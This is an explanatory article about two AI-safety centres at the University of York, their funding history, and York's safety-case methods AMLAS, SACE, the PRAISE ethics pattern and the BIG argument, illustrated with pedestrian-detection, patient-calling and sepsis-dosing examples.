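# SAINTS and the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York

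## What are the two centres, and how did one programme lead to both?

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) and SAINTS are two centres at the University of York, in northern England, that work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) and of autonomous systems such as robots, driverless cars and crewless ships. The CfAA is a research centre that York runs in partnership with Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British engineering-safety charity. SAINTS trains doctoral students. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a public research funder, pays for it as one of its Centres for Doctoral Training in AI, and its full name is now the UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems. Both centres grew out of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP), which York and the Foundation began in 2018. They share some leaders and a building, the university's Institute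 for Safe Autonomy.

### Assurance, safety cases and argument patterns

Assurance has a narrower meaning at York than in ordinary speech. The University of York's *Assurance* page describes it as a way of creating "justified-confidence" that a system will operate as expected in a given context. The justification has to come from evidence and a structured argument. Engineers set these out in a safety case to show that the system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting.

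Suppose a man has built a tree house, and his neighbour asks whether her children can play in it. To make a safety case, rather than just tell her it's fine, he would start with a claim narrow enough to defend, such as that the tree house is safe enough for up to four children under ten, in dry weather, with an adult in the garden. He would then break that claim into smaller ones: the platform will hold, nobody will fall over the edge, and nobody will slip off the ladder. As evidence for the platform, he might point to the 250 kilograms of sandbags he left on it overnight, about twice what four children of that age weigh. He would also need to explain why the smaller claims add up to the main one, perhaps because the two of them walked round the tree and listed every way a child could get hurt. This explanation is often the weak part of a safety case. Even if the platform, railing and ladder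 are all sound, the tree house could still be dangerous if nobody checked for a wasps' nest.

An argument pattern is a template of claims, reasons and kinds of evidence, with the particulars of his argument removed so that somebody else can fill in their own. If the neighbour builds her own tree house, she can reuse the claim that the platform will hold a certain load, backed by a load test, but she has to run the test herself because his sandbags tested a different branch. AMLAS, York's method for a single machine-learned component, and SACE, its method for a whole autonomous system, both provide argument patterns.

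A safety case can become invalid as a system and its use change, and this problem is worse for AI systems. In its summary of York's proposal for SAINTS, UKRI (2023) gave the example of an AI-enabled cancer screening service, which would have to adapt to regional differences in care and to new medical knowledge without putting patients at risk. Developers may retrain such a system after its release, or it may keep learning while in use, and the people around it change their habits as they find out how well it performs. This is why the word "lifelong" appeared in the doctoral centre's original name, Lifelong Safety Assurance of AI-enabled Autonomous Systems.

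### The programme that came first

The AAIP was a response to Lloyd's Register Foundation's foresight review of robotics and autonomous systems. Sources differ on the review's date. Kelly, in a September 2018 talk, *Introduction to the Assuring Autonomy International Programme*, dated it to October 2016, and the University of York (2017) also gave 2016 when it announced the programme. The Foundation's project page, *Centre for Assuring Autonomy*, gives 2018 next to the review, but that can't be the publication date because York cited the review in November 2017. The 2018 probably refers to the partnership, which is mentioned in the same sentence.

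The reviewers had found "white spaces", or gaps, in the assurance and regulation of these machines. Tim Kelly, a York professor on the programme's team, listed some reasons they were hard to fill. Safety engineers have traditionally asked what happens when something fails, but a driverless car can hurt somebody even when every part works as designed, so they would have to assure its normal functions too. They would also need a way to see what an AI had learnt. If the AI kept learning in operation, a safety argument they had finished before release might no longer apply to it.

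York and the Foundation announced the AAIP on 9 November 2017. The contract began in January 2018, initially for five years, with John McDermid, a York specialist in systems and software safety, as director. Kelly called the approach "bottom up". The AAIP would pay teams, many of them outside York, to work on real prototypes or deployments, which it called demonstrator projects, and its researchers would draw general guidance from those teams' experience. The programme also included basic research, training for professionals and support for researchers abroad. All of this work contributed to the Body of Knowledge, a free online collection of guidance.

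Kelly could name the first five demonstrators by September 2018:

- assistive robots in healthcare, under Bristol Robotics
- construction machines that work together, with Volvo Construction Equipment in Sweden
- collaborative robots in flexible manufacturing, in Italy
- autonomous medication management in a hospital intensive care unit in Derby
- autonomous road vehicles, under the firm Adelard, with vehicles in Japan

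McDermid had already announced a second call at the official launch on 5 July, with awards of £100,000 to £500,000 for up to ten projects (University of York, *York hosts the launch of major autonomous programme*, 2018). Five more projects shared £1.2 million in July 2019 (University of York, *£1.2 million invested in research to build trust and confidence in robotics*, 2019).

The demonstrator teams' work varied considerably. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Helping develop the new autonomous world, safely* gives two examples. The Volvo project concerned a semi-automated quarry, where researchers investigated and adapted techniques for hazard analysis, the systematic search for things that could go wrong. Another team built a prototype robot that hangs from the ceiling of a home and gives frail older people physical and cognitive help. The team experimented with uses that carers, health professionals,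 regulators and possible users had suggested, and also studied whether users trusted the robot and what they noticed and learnt.

By the end, the programme had 26 demonstrators. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) publishes Demonstrator Project Review* puts the portfolio at over £5.5 million, a little over £200,000 a project. If all of that came out of the AAIP's £12 million, the demonstrators took up nearly half the budget. The programme ran until 2023, six years instead of the planned five, and the University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme* reports 169 peer-reviewed papers and over 1,000 people trained. These are York's own figures, and they measure the programme's activity rather than whether a quarry or a hospital ward became safer.

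York also planned a new building, with laboratories and test equipment for up to 100 researchers and support staff. It expected to start work in April 2020 and open the building in 2021 (University of York, *York to establish new £35m research facility for safety of robotics*, 2019). The university launched it as the Institute for Safe Autonomy, a £45 million facility, in February 2024, and chose Ruth Boumphrey, the Foundation's chief executive, to open it (University of York, 2024).

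### The doctoral award and the launch of the CfAA

The Foundation awarded York follow-on money in the year to June 2023, before the AAIP had finished, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Report and financial statements 30 June 2023* (2023). Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Report and financial statements 30 June 2024* (2024) says the first grant paid for new knowledge and for assurance frameworks that York made from it. The second, which set up the CfAA, was for applying those frameworks to real uses of the technology, and for skills and education. In an early example of application, the Foundation asked CfAA experts for a quick independent assessment of the wording of the International Maritime Organization's draft code for autonomous ships. By the Foundation's account, their findings helped show that the draft needed more work.

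The doctoral centre was developing at the same time. UKRI's panels met on 25 and 26 April 2023 and invited 32 teams, including York's, to submit full proposals. UKRI then funded twelve centres, including York's. The University of York's *Doctoral Training Centre for next generation of AI experts established at York* (2023) announced the award on 31 October, the day before the British government's AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park. Applications for the first cohort opened that December. The CfAA launched later, and the news list on the University of York's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* site dates the launch to 3 April 2024. SAINTS therefore had its grant and was recruiting students while its sister centre was still called the AAIP, which helps to explain some of the confusion about how the two are related.

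The AAIP team wanted a doctoral centre because it had come to see a need for a "pipeline" of PhD graduates, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Doctoral Training Centre for next generation of Safe AI experts*. These graduates would build on AMLAS and SACE and have the skills to work with industry, regulators and policy-makers. Ibrahim Habli, the AAIP's research director and the new director of SAINTS, stressed that methods for dealing with safety already existed, so "we don't need to reinvent the wheel". He wanted students to use those methods to study how safe people are from AI right now. He also mentioned a global report in which three out of five people were wary of AI, even though robots are already in people's homes, and he wanted the centre to look at what was causing this disconnect.

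These two explanations conflict slightly. If the methods exist, it's not obvious why York needed to train 60 more researchers, the number in its proposal. The proposal's explanation is more convincing. It says there was a shortage of people who know how to keep an AI system safe over its whole life, as well as how to design it safely. Neither Habli nor the Foundation gave a figure for that shortage.

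Doctoral work on the subject wasn't new to York either. In a 2018 talk, Kelly described a European network in which York shared PhD students with institutes in Kaiserslautern, Toulouse and Leuven, on topics such as moving safety cases from design time to run time. SAINTS gave York its own programme and a wider range of disciplines. The University of York's *UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems (SAINTS)* page lists philosophy, law, sociology and health sciences alongside AI and engineering.

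### Who pays for what

The Foundation pledged £10 million of the AAIP's £12 million, and York pledged the other £2 million. Kelly said York's share was for management and leadership.

The CfAA's funding is harder to establish. The University of York's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* home page calls it a "£10m partnership", and Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Confidence in autonomous systems key to wide-scale adoption in the maritime industry* describes a new £10 million centre. The Foundation may not have given York £10 million twice, though, because its project page lists a single grant value of £13.9 million for 2017 to 2028, a period that covers both the AAIP and the CfAA. Subtracting the first £10 million leaves only £3.9 million for the second grant. If this reading is right, either York and other partners supply most of the CfAA's £10 million, or the £10 million label is left over from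 the first grant. The first explanation seems more likely, given the word "partnership", but it is a guess.

The programme's funding is easily confused with the cost of the Institute for Safe Autonomy building. In its 2023 accounts, Lloyd's Register Foundation wrote that the York programme had spent £41.6 million on creating the Institute, which a £12 million programme can't have done. The sum looks like the cost of the Institute, which was £35 million in the 2019 plan (£10.5 million of public money and £24.5 million from industrial and philanthropic partners) and £45 million by the launch. In 2019 the University of York also described the Foundation's £10 million for the AAIP as part of the wider initiative around the building, so adding up York's announcements risks counting that money twice.

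UKRI funds SAINTS. Its award notice gives a total of £117 million for all 12 centres, with no separate figure for York. An even split would give each centre just under £10 million. The centres' partners contributed another £110 million, partly in cash and partly in kind, such as the use of facilities or experts' time. A total for SAINTS alone could therefore be much higher or lower depending on whether it includes the partners' share.

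Lloyd's Register Foundation's own support for SAINTS appears to be in kind. In 2023 it talked about secondments to regulators or policy-making bodies and putting students in touch with experts around the world, but did not mention cash.

### Is SAINTS part of the CfAA?

Sources differ on who won the UKRI funding and on how SAINTS relates to the CfAA. Lloyd's Register Foundation announced in 2023 that the AAIP had won the funding, while York, in its version of the same announcement, said the university had won it. In its 2024 accounts the Foundation also credited the university, but said York had won the doctoral funding "as part of the new centre". The CfAA calls SAINTS "our" doctoral centre on the University of York's *UKRI AI SAINTS CDT* page. DNV, a ship classification society that funds two SAINTS students, put SAINTS "within the CfAA" in its 2025 announcement of a joint project, *New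 partnership significant step towards safety assurance in Maritime Autonomy*. After an exchange of visits in early 2026, it used "CfAA/SAINTS" in *Strengthening Research Collaboration Through Reciprocal Visits*. The Institute for Safe Autonomy lists the two side by side, with the CfAA as a research centre inside the Institute and SAINTS as a PhD programme.

The grant documents fit the Institute's description best. UKRI named the University of York as the holder of the award. In the summary of the outline proposal (grant reference EP/Y008782/1), UKRI listed a team of eleven, all under the university's name, with Habli as principal investigator. Neither the AAIP nor the Foundation appears in that summary. The outline was an early version of the bid, so the full proposal may have included more about partners, but the award notice also supports the Institute's description.

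DNV's first wording had some basis, though. According to the summary, the students would work in "a world-leading centre of excellence for safety assurance" at the Institute, and in April 2023 that most likely meant the AAIP. So "within the CfAA" fairly describes where SAINTS students work day to day, but it is misleading about who holds their grant. York itself hasn't always kept the two centres separate. In October 2023 it gave the AAIP's email address for questions about SAINTS. The University of York's *Our research priorities* also lists "Lifelong safety assurance of AI-enabled autonomous systems", the title under which SAINTS won its funding, as the first of the CfAA's three research areas.

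## How do AMLAS and SACE build a safety case?

A team building a driverless car might use AMLAS for the part that finds people in camera images and SACE for the car as a whole. With either method, the team works in stages as it develops the system. At the end of each stage, it fills in part of an argument pattern with the documents and test results it has just produced. The filled-in patterns, linked together, make up the safety case.

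### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS came first, in February 2021. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson et al., 2021) divides the work into six stages. It presents its argument patterns in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of diagramming an argument's claims, context and evidence.

| Stage | What goes in | What evidence comes out | What claim it supports |
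|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Safety requirements for the whole system; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component | The safety requirements that fall on the component | The component meets those requirements in the environment the team has defined |
| Safety requirements | The component's requirements | Measurable requirements on the learned model; results of expert review or simulation | The measurable requirements keep the intent of the originals, and the model meets them |
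| Data | The measurable requirements | Data requirements and their justification; three datasets; a log of how the team made them; validation results | The data are good enough for training and testing the model |
| Model learning | The measurable requirements; development data and internal test data | The model; a log of design decisions; internal test results | The team developed the model in a suitable way, and it passes the internal tests |
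| Model verification | The model; the measurable requirements; data the developers haven't seen | Test results, mathematical proofs or both; a log showing that the checks were independent | The model meets each requirement on unfamiliar inputs |
| Deployment | The model; the system's safety requirements; realistic scenarios | Results of tests inside the system; a log of errors to expect | The component still meets its requirements inside the system and will go on doing so in use |

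A team will usually repeat some stages. If the model fails verification in fog, for example, the team may have to collect foggy images, retrain the model, or reconsider the requirement.

The argument rests on the assumption that the component already has the right safety requirements. AMLAS users must state this assumption, but the support for it belongs in the wider system's safety case. The acceptable level of risk also comes from outside, usually from regulators or experts in the field.

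### A pedestrian at a crossing

Hawkins and colleagues illustrated several stages with a car that has to detect pedestrians at a crossing. The example comes from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020), which describes an experiment by researchers at York and Bosch, the German engineering company. The researchers began with the rule that the car must stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. This rule applies to the car as a whole, whether or not it uses machine learning.

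In the scoping stage, this becomes a requirement on the component that detects objects. When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the component must identify people on or close to the crossing in their correct position. Gauerhof and colleagues chose 50 metres as the distance the car needs to stop comfortably from 60 kilometres an hour, if it slows by about 20 kilometres an hour each second. But at that rate the car would stop in about three seconds and 25 metres. It would cover 50 metres in that time only if it didn't brake at all. The extra 25 metres would give the car a sensible margin of a second and a half to react, though the paper doesn't mention one. The requirement is explicit enough for a reviewer to check the calculation.

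"Correct position" is still too vague for a neural network that draws boxes around parts of an image, so the AMLAS guidance turns it into a requirement that each box be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would hold the whole person. Every team must set performance and robustness requirements, and the guidance gives examples of both. For performance, the component must locate the feature it is looking for to within 5 pixels in each image, and identify whether anyone is in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. For robustness, it must do this across the range of lighting the car will meet, and whatever the person's pose.

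Hawkins and colleagues didn't derive the 0.93 threshold from the risk to a pedestrian, and on its own it could be dangerously misleading. If 95 out of every 100 images showed an empty crossing, a component that never reported anybody would score 0.95 and pass. For this sort of reason, their guidance warns against relying on a single measure. A real team would also need a limit on missed people. Gauerhof and colleagues allowed their component to miss a person in no more than one in five frames of a video.

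The requirements on the model then determine what data the team needs. AMLAS sorts data requirements under four headings:

- **Relevance:** the images should show the road from about the height of the car's own camera, so aerial views are no use.
- **Completeness:** they should cover the times of day and kinds of light in which the car will drive.
- **Accuracy:** the labels should mark each pedestrian's position consistently, for example by the part of the body closest to the road.
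- **Balance:** no important group or condition should be badly under-represented.

Completeness soon becomes unmanageable. In another of the guidance's examples, a system has to recognise 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight levels of obstruction. That makes 16,856 combinations. Few teams could cover all of them, so most have to find the gaps and explain why each one doesn't matter.

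Gauerhof and colleagues tried this with JAAD, a public collection of driving videos. Their imaginary car would drive in Britain, but the videos came from North America and Eastern Europe and showed no Pelican crossings, which are common in Britain. Nobody in the videos was running or carrying an umbrella, and the researchers found no people with disabilities. Most of the pedestrians were also much closer than 50 metres. The researchers concluded that the dataset wasn't good enough for the safety case, although it could help a team explore and refine its requirements.

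They trained a model on it anyway. By a standard measure that averages over different false alarm rates, the model missed 29% of pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall, and 47% of those between 50 and 75 pixels. These percentages can't be compared directly with the 0.93, but the pattern is worrying because the smallest pedestrians in the image are likely to be the furthest away, and the car has to find them while it still has room to stop.

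The experiment ended before verification and deployment, so only the guidance describes these stages. In verification, people independent of the developers try to make the model fail on images the developers haven't seen. They might blur parts of an image, as dirt on the lens would. They can also use formal verification, a mathematical proof that the model has some property, but such proofs are hard to relate to real driving conditions. For example, engineers can learn very little about how the model handles rain from a proof that its answer stays the same if no pixel value changes by more than 0.06.

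Once the model is deployed, the rest of the car can make up for its mistakes. In a separate illustration, where the required accuracy is 80%, the system combines the model's results from several frames in a row and uses the majority result. If a model were right 80% of the time and its errors were independent, a majority vote over five frames would be right about 94% of the time. But a model that misses somebody in a dark coat in one frame will probably miss them in the next, so the real gain would be smaller. The team therefore has to test the finished system rather than rely on this calculation.

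### From the component to the whole car

The guidance also gives an example in which the car monitors the light level and hands control back to the driver if it gets too dark. A safety case for the pedestrian detector can't show that the handover is safe, because the driver isn't part of the detector. York published the first version of *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (2022) to deal with the whole system. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) revised it in July, mainly changing the last of its eight stages.

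SACE starts with the operating context. The team defines what the system will do by itself and under what conditions, then describes the scenarios it could meet. "Walls" is too vague a description for an office robot if its laser sensors can't detect translucent ones, and a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area needs separate entries for adults and children. Nobody can list everything that might happen on a city street, so the team has to explain why it thinks it has missed very little.

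Next, the team looks for hazardous scenarios. At each point where the system makes a decision, they compare what is really there with what the system has detected, and go through the possible actions. At the crossing, the obvious danger is that the car fails to detect a pedestrian and drives on. Somebody could also be hurt if the car stops for a pedestrian who doesn't exist and the car behind runs into it.

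The third stage produces a safe operating concept, which sets out how the whole system must behave to keep these risks low enough. The rule about stopping for a pedestrian would belong in this concept. It can also restrict the system when something goes wrong. For example, a shuttle that has lost its long-range sensors might carry its passengers to a safe place at low speed.

The team then works down through the design, from the car to its subsystems and their components, and repeats three stages at each level. First, it breaks the safety requirements into more detailed ones without losing their intent. Next, it justifies the design, including how the system will cope with faults and unexpected conditions. Backups need to differ from each other, because a second camera may not help much if both fail in the same light. Finally, the team looks for hazardous failures that the design introduced.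 In one of the guidance's examples, the chosen cameras work poorly in bright, low sunlight, so the shuttle may drive too close to the footpath.

The seventh stage covers operation outside the intended context. An agricultural robot that can work in rain but not in snow may encounter sleet. Its developers need to show that it can recognise the boundary of its intended context, cross it safely and keep the risk low once outside. Handing over to a human is often a poor solution. Hawkins and colleagues cite around 35 seconds for a driver to stabilise the steering after taking over. At 60 kilometres an hour, a car would travel almost 600 metres in that time. The handover in the AMLAS example would therefore have to start well before it was too dark for the pedestrian detector.

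In the last stage, the team verifies that the system meets its safety requirements at each level. Road tests are plainly relevant but can only sample what might happen. Simulations can cover more situations, including dangerous ones, if the team can show that they are realistic enough. Proofs cover every case in a mathematical model of the car, but the model may leave out something important about the car or the road, so the guidance recommends using proofs together with tests.

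### Where the AMLAS argument fits

The top claim of a SACE safety case is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The argument splits this claim into operation inside and outside the intended context, then traces the safety requirements down to individual components. For a component that uses machine learning, the team can insert the AMLAS argument, whose top claim is that the component meets its safety requirements. AMLAS assumes that those requirements are the right ones, and the SACE argument gives reasons to think so. In Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance*, Richard Hawkins, who worked on both methods, described SACE as sitting above AMLAS.

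*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu et al., 2024) describes two further York methods that link AMLAS and SACE. One is for finding errors in the system's picture of the world, such as a missed pedestrian, that could lead to a dangerous decision. The other is for finding decisions that would be dangerous even if that picture were perfect, such as a car not slowing down for a pedestrian it has detected. Both help the team work out the safety requirements for each part of the system.

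### Who has used the methods?

The use of AMLAS is better documented than that of SACE. McDermid and colleagues reported that York researchers and the satellite company Craft Prospect had applied AMLAS to a system that detects wildfires from space, where an error in a fire's location or size could endanger firefighters. Researchers had also used it for an AI system that advises doctors on treating sepsis.

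The most useful early test of AMLAS came from a team that included none of its developers. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes how they built a safety case for a pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system, following the AMLAS process, which produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. So outsiders could follow the guidance, but they had to work out many details themselves.

Other researchers have since adapted the methods. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) presents AMLAS-RL, a version for systems that learn by trial and reward, whereas the original AMLAS concentrated on models that learn from labelled examples before release. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) presents SACRED, a method strongly influenced by SACE, for autonomous trains still at the concept stage. In its survey of earlier work, *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving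 systems* (2026) lists AMLAS among recent assurance methods, alongside York's newer BIG argument. This shows that researchers still know AMLAS, but it is weak evidence that anyone is using it.

McDermid and colleagues wrote that they were working with the British Standards Institution on standards for aerospace, cars and healthcare, and helping to shape healthcare regulation. They didn't name a standard that requires AMLAS or SACE. They also didn't compare teams that used the methods with teams that didn't, which would be much better evidence that the methods make systems safer.

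### Can a team argue its way to the answer it wants?

Safety cases had critics well before York applied them to machine learning. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists four criticisms from earlier work: there is too little guidance on building a good argument, safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, they depend on a supportive regulatory culture, and they handle uncertainty badly.

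York's methods help most with the lack of guidance, since they give a team the argument pattern and describe the work needed to fill it in. They also help somewhat with uncertainty, because the patterns mark where the team has to argue separately for its confidence in, for example, its list of hazards. This makes doubts easier to find, though it doesn't measure them.

Confirmation bias is harder to deal with. A company about to launch a car wants its safety claim to be true, and it also writes the argument for that claim. The patterns repeatedly require the company to justify that something is "sufficient". AMLAS requires independent verification with data the developers haven't seen, though it doesn't discuss confirmation bias by name. Under SACE, the people who review the design of a high-risk system may need to come from another organisation.

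These rules protect the test results better than they protect the argument. Hidden test data can stop developers from tuning a model to pass, but the same company can still decide that 0.93 is good enough. The pedestrian experiment shows that explicit requirements can lead a team to an unwelcome answer, since the researchers rejected the dataset they had used, but they had no product to sell. Under commercial pressure, a sceptical outside reviewer probably matters more than the pattern, and a guidance document can't provide one. The related field of security cases has a similar weakness. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) found that the literature it reviewed notably lacked ways to check the quality of a case.

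A more recent criticism is that AMLAS is mainly for use during development. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) argues that it doesn't fully deal with systems that learn or adapt in use, and that few tools exist to automate the work. AMLAS does require monitoring after release, and a team must repeat the deployment stage whenever it updates the component. That might work for a new version every few months, but not for a model that changes while the car is on the road. SACE doesn't solve this either, because it leaves managing safety during operation and maintenance to other guidance. McDermid and colleagues accepted that keeping a system safe throughout its life still needed work, and SAINTS's original name referred to this problem.

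Neither method has a universal threshold for "safe enough". A team using AMLAS can take its criteria from the performance of an existing system, from standards or from the views of experts and users. SACE assumes that an acceptable definition exists. People don't readily agree on one, even for cars. No option won a majority when the UK Law Commission asked whether a driverless car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who doesn't cause accidents, or safer than the average driver.

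There are good reasons not to set one number for every component. Mistaking a 40 mph sign for a 30 mph sign is much less dangerous than mistaking it for a 70 mph sign, and a pedestrian detector with a reliable backup can safely make more errors than one without. These differences are a weaker reason to be vague about how much evidence a team needs, and McDermid and colleagues admitted that their approach isn't precise about that either.

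Leaving the threshold open also gives a lot of power to whoever sets it. Hawkins and colleagues point out in the SACE guidance that the engineers who build a driverless car judge whether its risks are acceptable, while its passengers and other road users bear those risks. SACE requires the engineers to document and communicate the basis for their judgement, but leaves the ethical questions to separate guidance.

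## How does York argue that an AI system is ethically acceptable and safe as a whole?

York addresses the ethical questions that SACE leaves open with the ethics assurance argument, a pattern for showing that a particular use of an AI system is ethically acceptable. The BIG argument of 2025 combines this pattern with SACE and AMLAS, so that a single safety case can cover issues ranging from a system's fairness to its training data.

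### What would make an AI system ethically acceptable?

*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) illustrates its argument pattern, PRAISE, with an imaginary robo-taxi service that takes passengers from a city's main railway station. The top claim is that the service will be ethically acceptable for its intended purpose and context, meaning that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to run it.

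The word "reasonably" matters because somebody will object to almost anything. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, the York researchers assume that people want an outcome that others with the same attitude could accept, rather than just an advantage for themselves. On those terms, a taxi driver who would lose his living and get nothing in return could probably object, but a rival firm that simply wanted less competition couldn't.

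Four principles from medical ethics support the top claim, and transparency supports all four.

| Principle | What the team has to show | Example from the robo-taxi service |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | The system benefits people and will go on doing so | Easier travel for passengers and cleaner air for residents |
| Non-maleficence | The system causes no unjustified harm | The cars don't injure pedestrians or invade their privacy with cameras |
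| Respect for human autonomy | The system doesn't unduly limit people's control over their lives | A lone passenger at night may not want the car to pick up a drunk stag party |
| Justice | Benefits, risks and limits on autonomy are fairly shared | Human taxi drivers get retraining or other work |
| Transparency | People can get the information they need to check the other claims | Investigators can find out why the developers chose their training data |

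The team first draws up three tables, for benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy. These show how each group fares, including passengers, pedestrians, workers, the operator and the city council. The autonomy table covers only the people closest to the system. In it, the team records whether the system nudges or deceives them, whether it responds to what they care about, and whether they can give informed consent and stop it.

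The justice argument then considers the three tables together. Nobody should bear risk without any benefit, and anyone who bears risk for very little benefit should be compensated. If the team can't meet these conditions, it shouldn't deploy the system. The team also checks whether the service would make existing inequalities worse, for instance by forcing poorer residents to go further to find affordable transport.

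Finally, the team and the people affected, or their representatives, negotiate. They go back and forth between their intuitions, ethical principles and practical facts, adjusting the plan until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise. This process adapts John Rawls's "reflective equilibrium". The robo-taxi negotiators might agree to go ahead only if the council publishes air-quality data and reconsiders the service when the air gets worse. Nobody adds up a total score, so a large benefit to passengers can't cancel out a serious harm to a few drivers.

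Transparency covers both the machine's behaviour and the decisions of the people who built it. Porter and colleagues ask for information that is true, relevant, clear and of the right amount, because a developer could hide bad intentions in a mass of detail.

They also answer Luke Munn, who called AI ethics principles meaningless, isolated from engineering practice and toothless. Their pattern makes the principles more concrete and gives engineers a way to argue about trade-offs, but it can't be enforced unless a regulator asks for it. It also lacks agreed ways to measure non-physical harm and leaves open how far along the supply chain to look. A team that left out the people who labelled the training images could reach a very different answer about fairness from one that included them.

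### An AI that telephones patients

In *Ethics in conversation*, Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023) tried the pattern on Dora, an automated voice assistant made by the company Ufonia. Dora telephones patients, most often after cataract surgery, and identifies those who need to speak to a clinician. Twelve NHS trusts had commissioned it. Three of the six authors worked for Ufonia and three for York, and they went through the argument together in four workshops.

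They had fairly good evidence that Dora helps patients and hospitals:

- **Accuracy:** in early results from one study, Dora's recommendations had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 86%, judged against an eye doctor who didn't know what Dora had recommended.
- **Clinicians' time:** of 1,015 calls in routine use, patients completed 742, and 445 of those patients no longer needed an appointment. That is 60% of completed calls, but only 44% of all calls.
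- **Acceptability:** 170 patients, with an average age of 76, gave Dora a median of 9 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it.
- **Cost:** a comparison of 92 Dora follow-ups with 97 ordinary ones found a saving of about £2,550, or roughly £27 a patient.

With a sensitivity of 94%, Dora missed about one in seventeen of the patients the doctor would have picked out. Given the margin of error, the true rate could be as high as 15%. Kaas and colleagues judged that the developer's failure analysis and NHS safety standards had dealt sufficiently with many of the risks to patients. They didn't say how many missed patients would be acceptable, and they left a comparison with the safety of human callers for later.

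The workshops revealed more about clinicians. Dora might free them from routine calls, or it might leave them with only the difficult cases and burn them out faster. Hospitals decide whether to use it, so individual clinicians can't really consent, and they have little chance to step in once Dora is ringing 80 patients at once. It is also unclear whether a clinician would be liable for wrongly following or wrongly ignoring Dora's advice. Kaas and colleagues feared that clinicians could become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a machine they barely control.

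They suggested clearer rules on responsibility, and a call from a person for patients who want one. They also suggested that hospitals or Ufonia reinvest some of their gains in staff and infrastructure. Some patients, such as those who don't speak English well, would still be at a disadvantage, though they might benefit indirectly if Dora freed up appointments.

The team did not quite establish the argument's top claim. They found no clearly unacceptable combination of benefits and risks, but this finding depended on the assumption that the limits on autonomy weren't "undue". They left open whether this was true for clinicians, partly because the NHS already makes many such decisions for them. They also had no common scale for comparing, for example, a patient's convenience with a doctor's legal risk.

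A bigger weakness is that patient representatives, frontline clinicians and regulators had not yet taken part, though they were due to join later workshops. An outside engineer can check whether a pedestrian detector meets its requirements, but checking a claim that clinicians couldn't reasonably object requires clinicians. Still, the team did raise problems that were awkward for the company, which is some evidence that the pattern is more than a way of praising a product.

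### How does the BIG argument join the methods?

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, put the ethics argument at the top of the safety case. The next level has one or more arguments about whole systems, based on SACE. An aviation project might need one for its ground equipment and another for its aircraft. The level below that has arguments about the AI models inside each system. AMLAS covers models built for a specific purpose, and a new pattern covers general-purpose models.

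"Balanced" means the team considers safety along with values such as privacy and fairness. Habli and colleagues give the example of a robot that helps people with limited mobility get dressed at home. It has to monitor its users while they are partly undressed, so its designers have to address safety and privacy together. They need rules that cover both, and a way to find rules that conflict.

"Integrated" means that a reviewer can trace an ethical or clinical concern down to a technical decision, and back again. The sepsis project shows this best. The AI recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and a sudden change of dose can seriously harm a patient. The first version recommended a change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute in 35% of 2,160 cases. Clinicians had made such changes in 3% of them. The researchers added this penalty to the model's training:

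λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

The penalty is zero for changes of up to 0.75 and grows steadily above that, and λ sets its weight. Habli and colleagues also gave the model information about relative changes in dose. After retraining, it recommended large changes in 8% of cases. That is a big improvement but still nearly three times the clinicians' rate, and they don't say whether it is safe enough. The clinicians' rate may also be the wrong target, since Habli (2025) warns in *On the Meaning of AI Safety* that doctors' past performance can be a poor benchmark in new situations.

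"Grounded" means that the argument follows established safety practice, which starts from hazards in a particular setting. For the wildfire satellite, the hazards were that firefighters would miss a real fire or respond to a false alarm. The engineers therefore required the system to find 95% of the active fires its instrument captured, locate each to within 200 metres and alert the emergency services within three hours of the fire starting. It also had to raise no more false alarms than an existing service, which averaged 52 a month.

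These examples show that each part of the BIG argument can be useful. But they come from different systems, and none covers the full argument, from ethics down to the model. This is a serious gap because the connections between the parts are what the BIG argument adds to York's earlier methods. Habli and colleagues also call for case studies on real systems.

### What can a technical safety case miss?

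Intensive-care nurses are supposed to have a written prescription before they start an infusion, but in an emergency a doctor may write it after telling them to start. Habli and colleagues use this example to show how an AI could disrupt care if it required an electronic prescription first. The AI could delay treatment even if it worked exactly as its designers intended.

In *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) looked for this kind of problem in 22 of the AAIP's demonstrator projects. Only one, on AI for the Welsh Ambulance Service, had used a method for studying the wider work system. Its researchers observed and interviewed people to learn how staff, tasks, tools, surroundings and the organisation affected one another.

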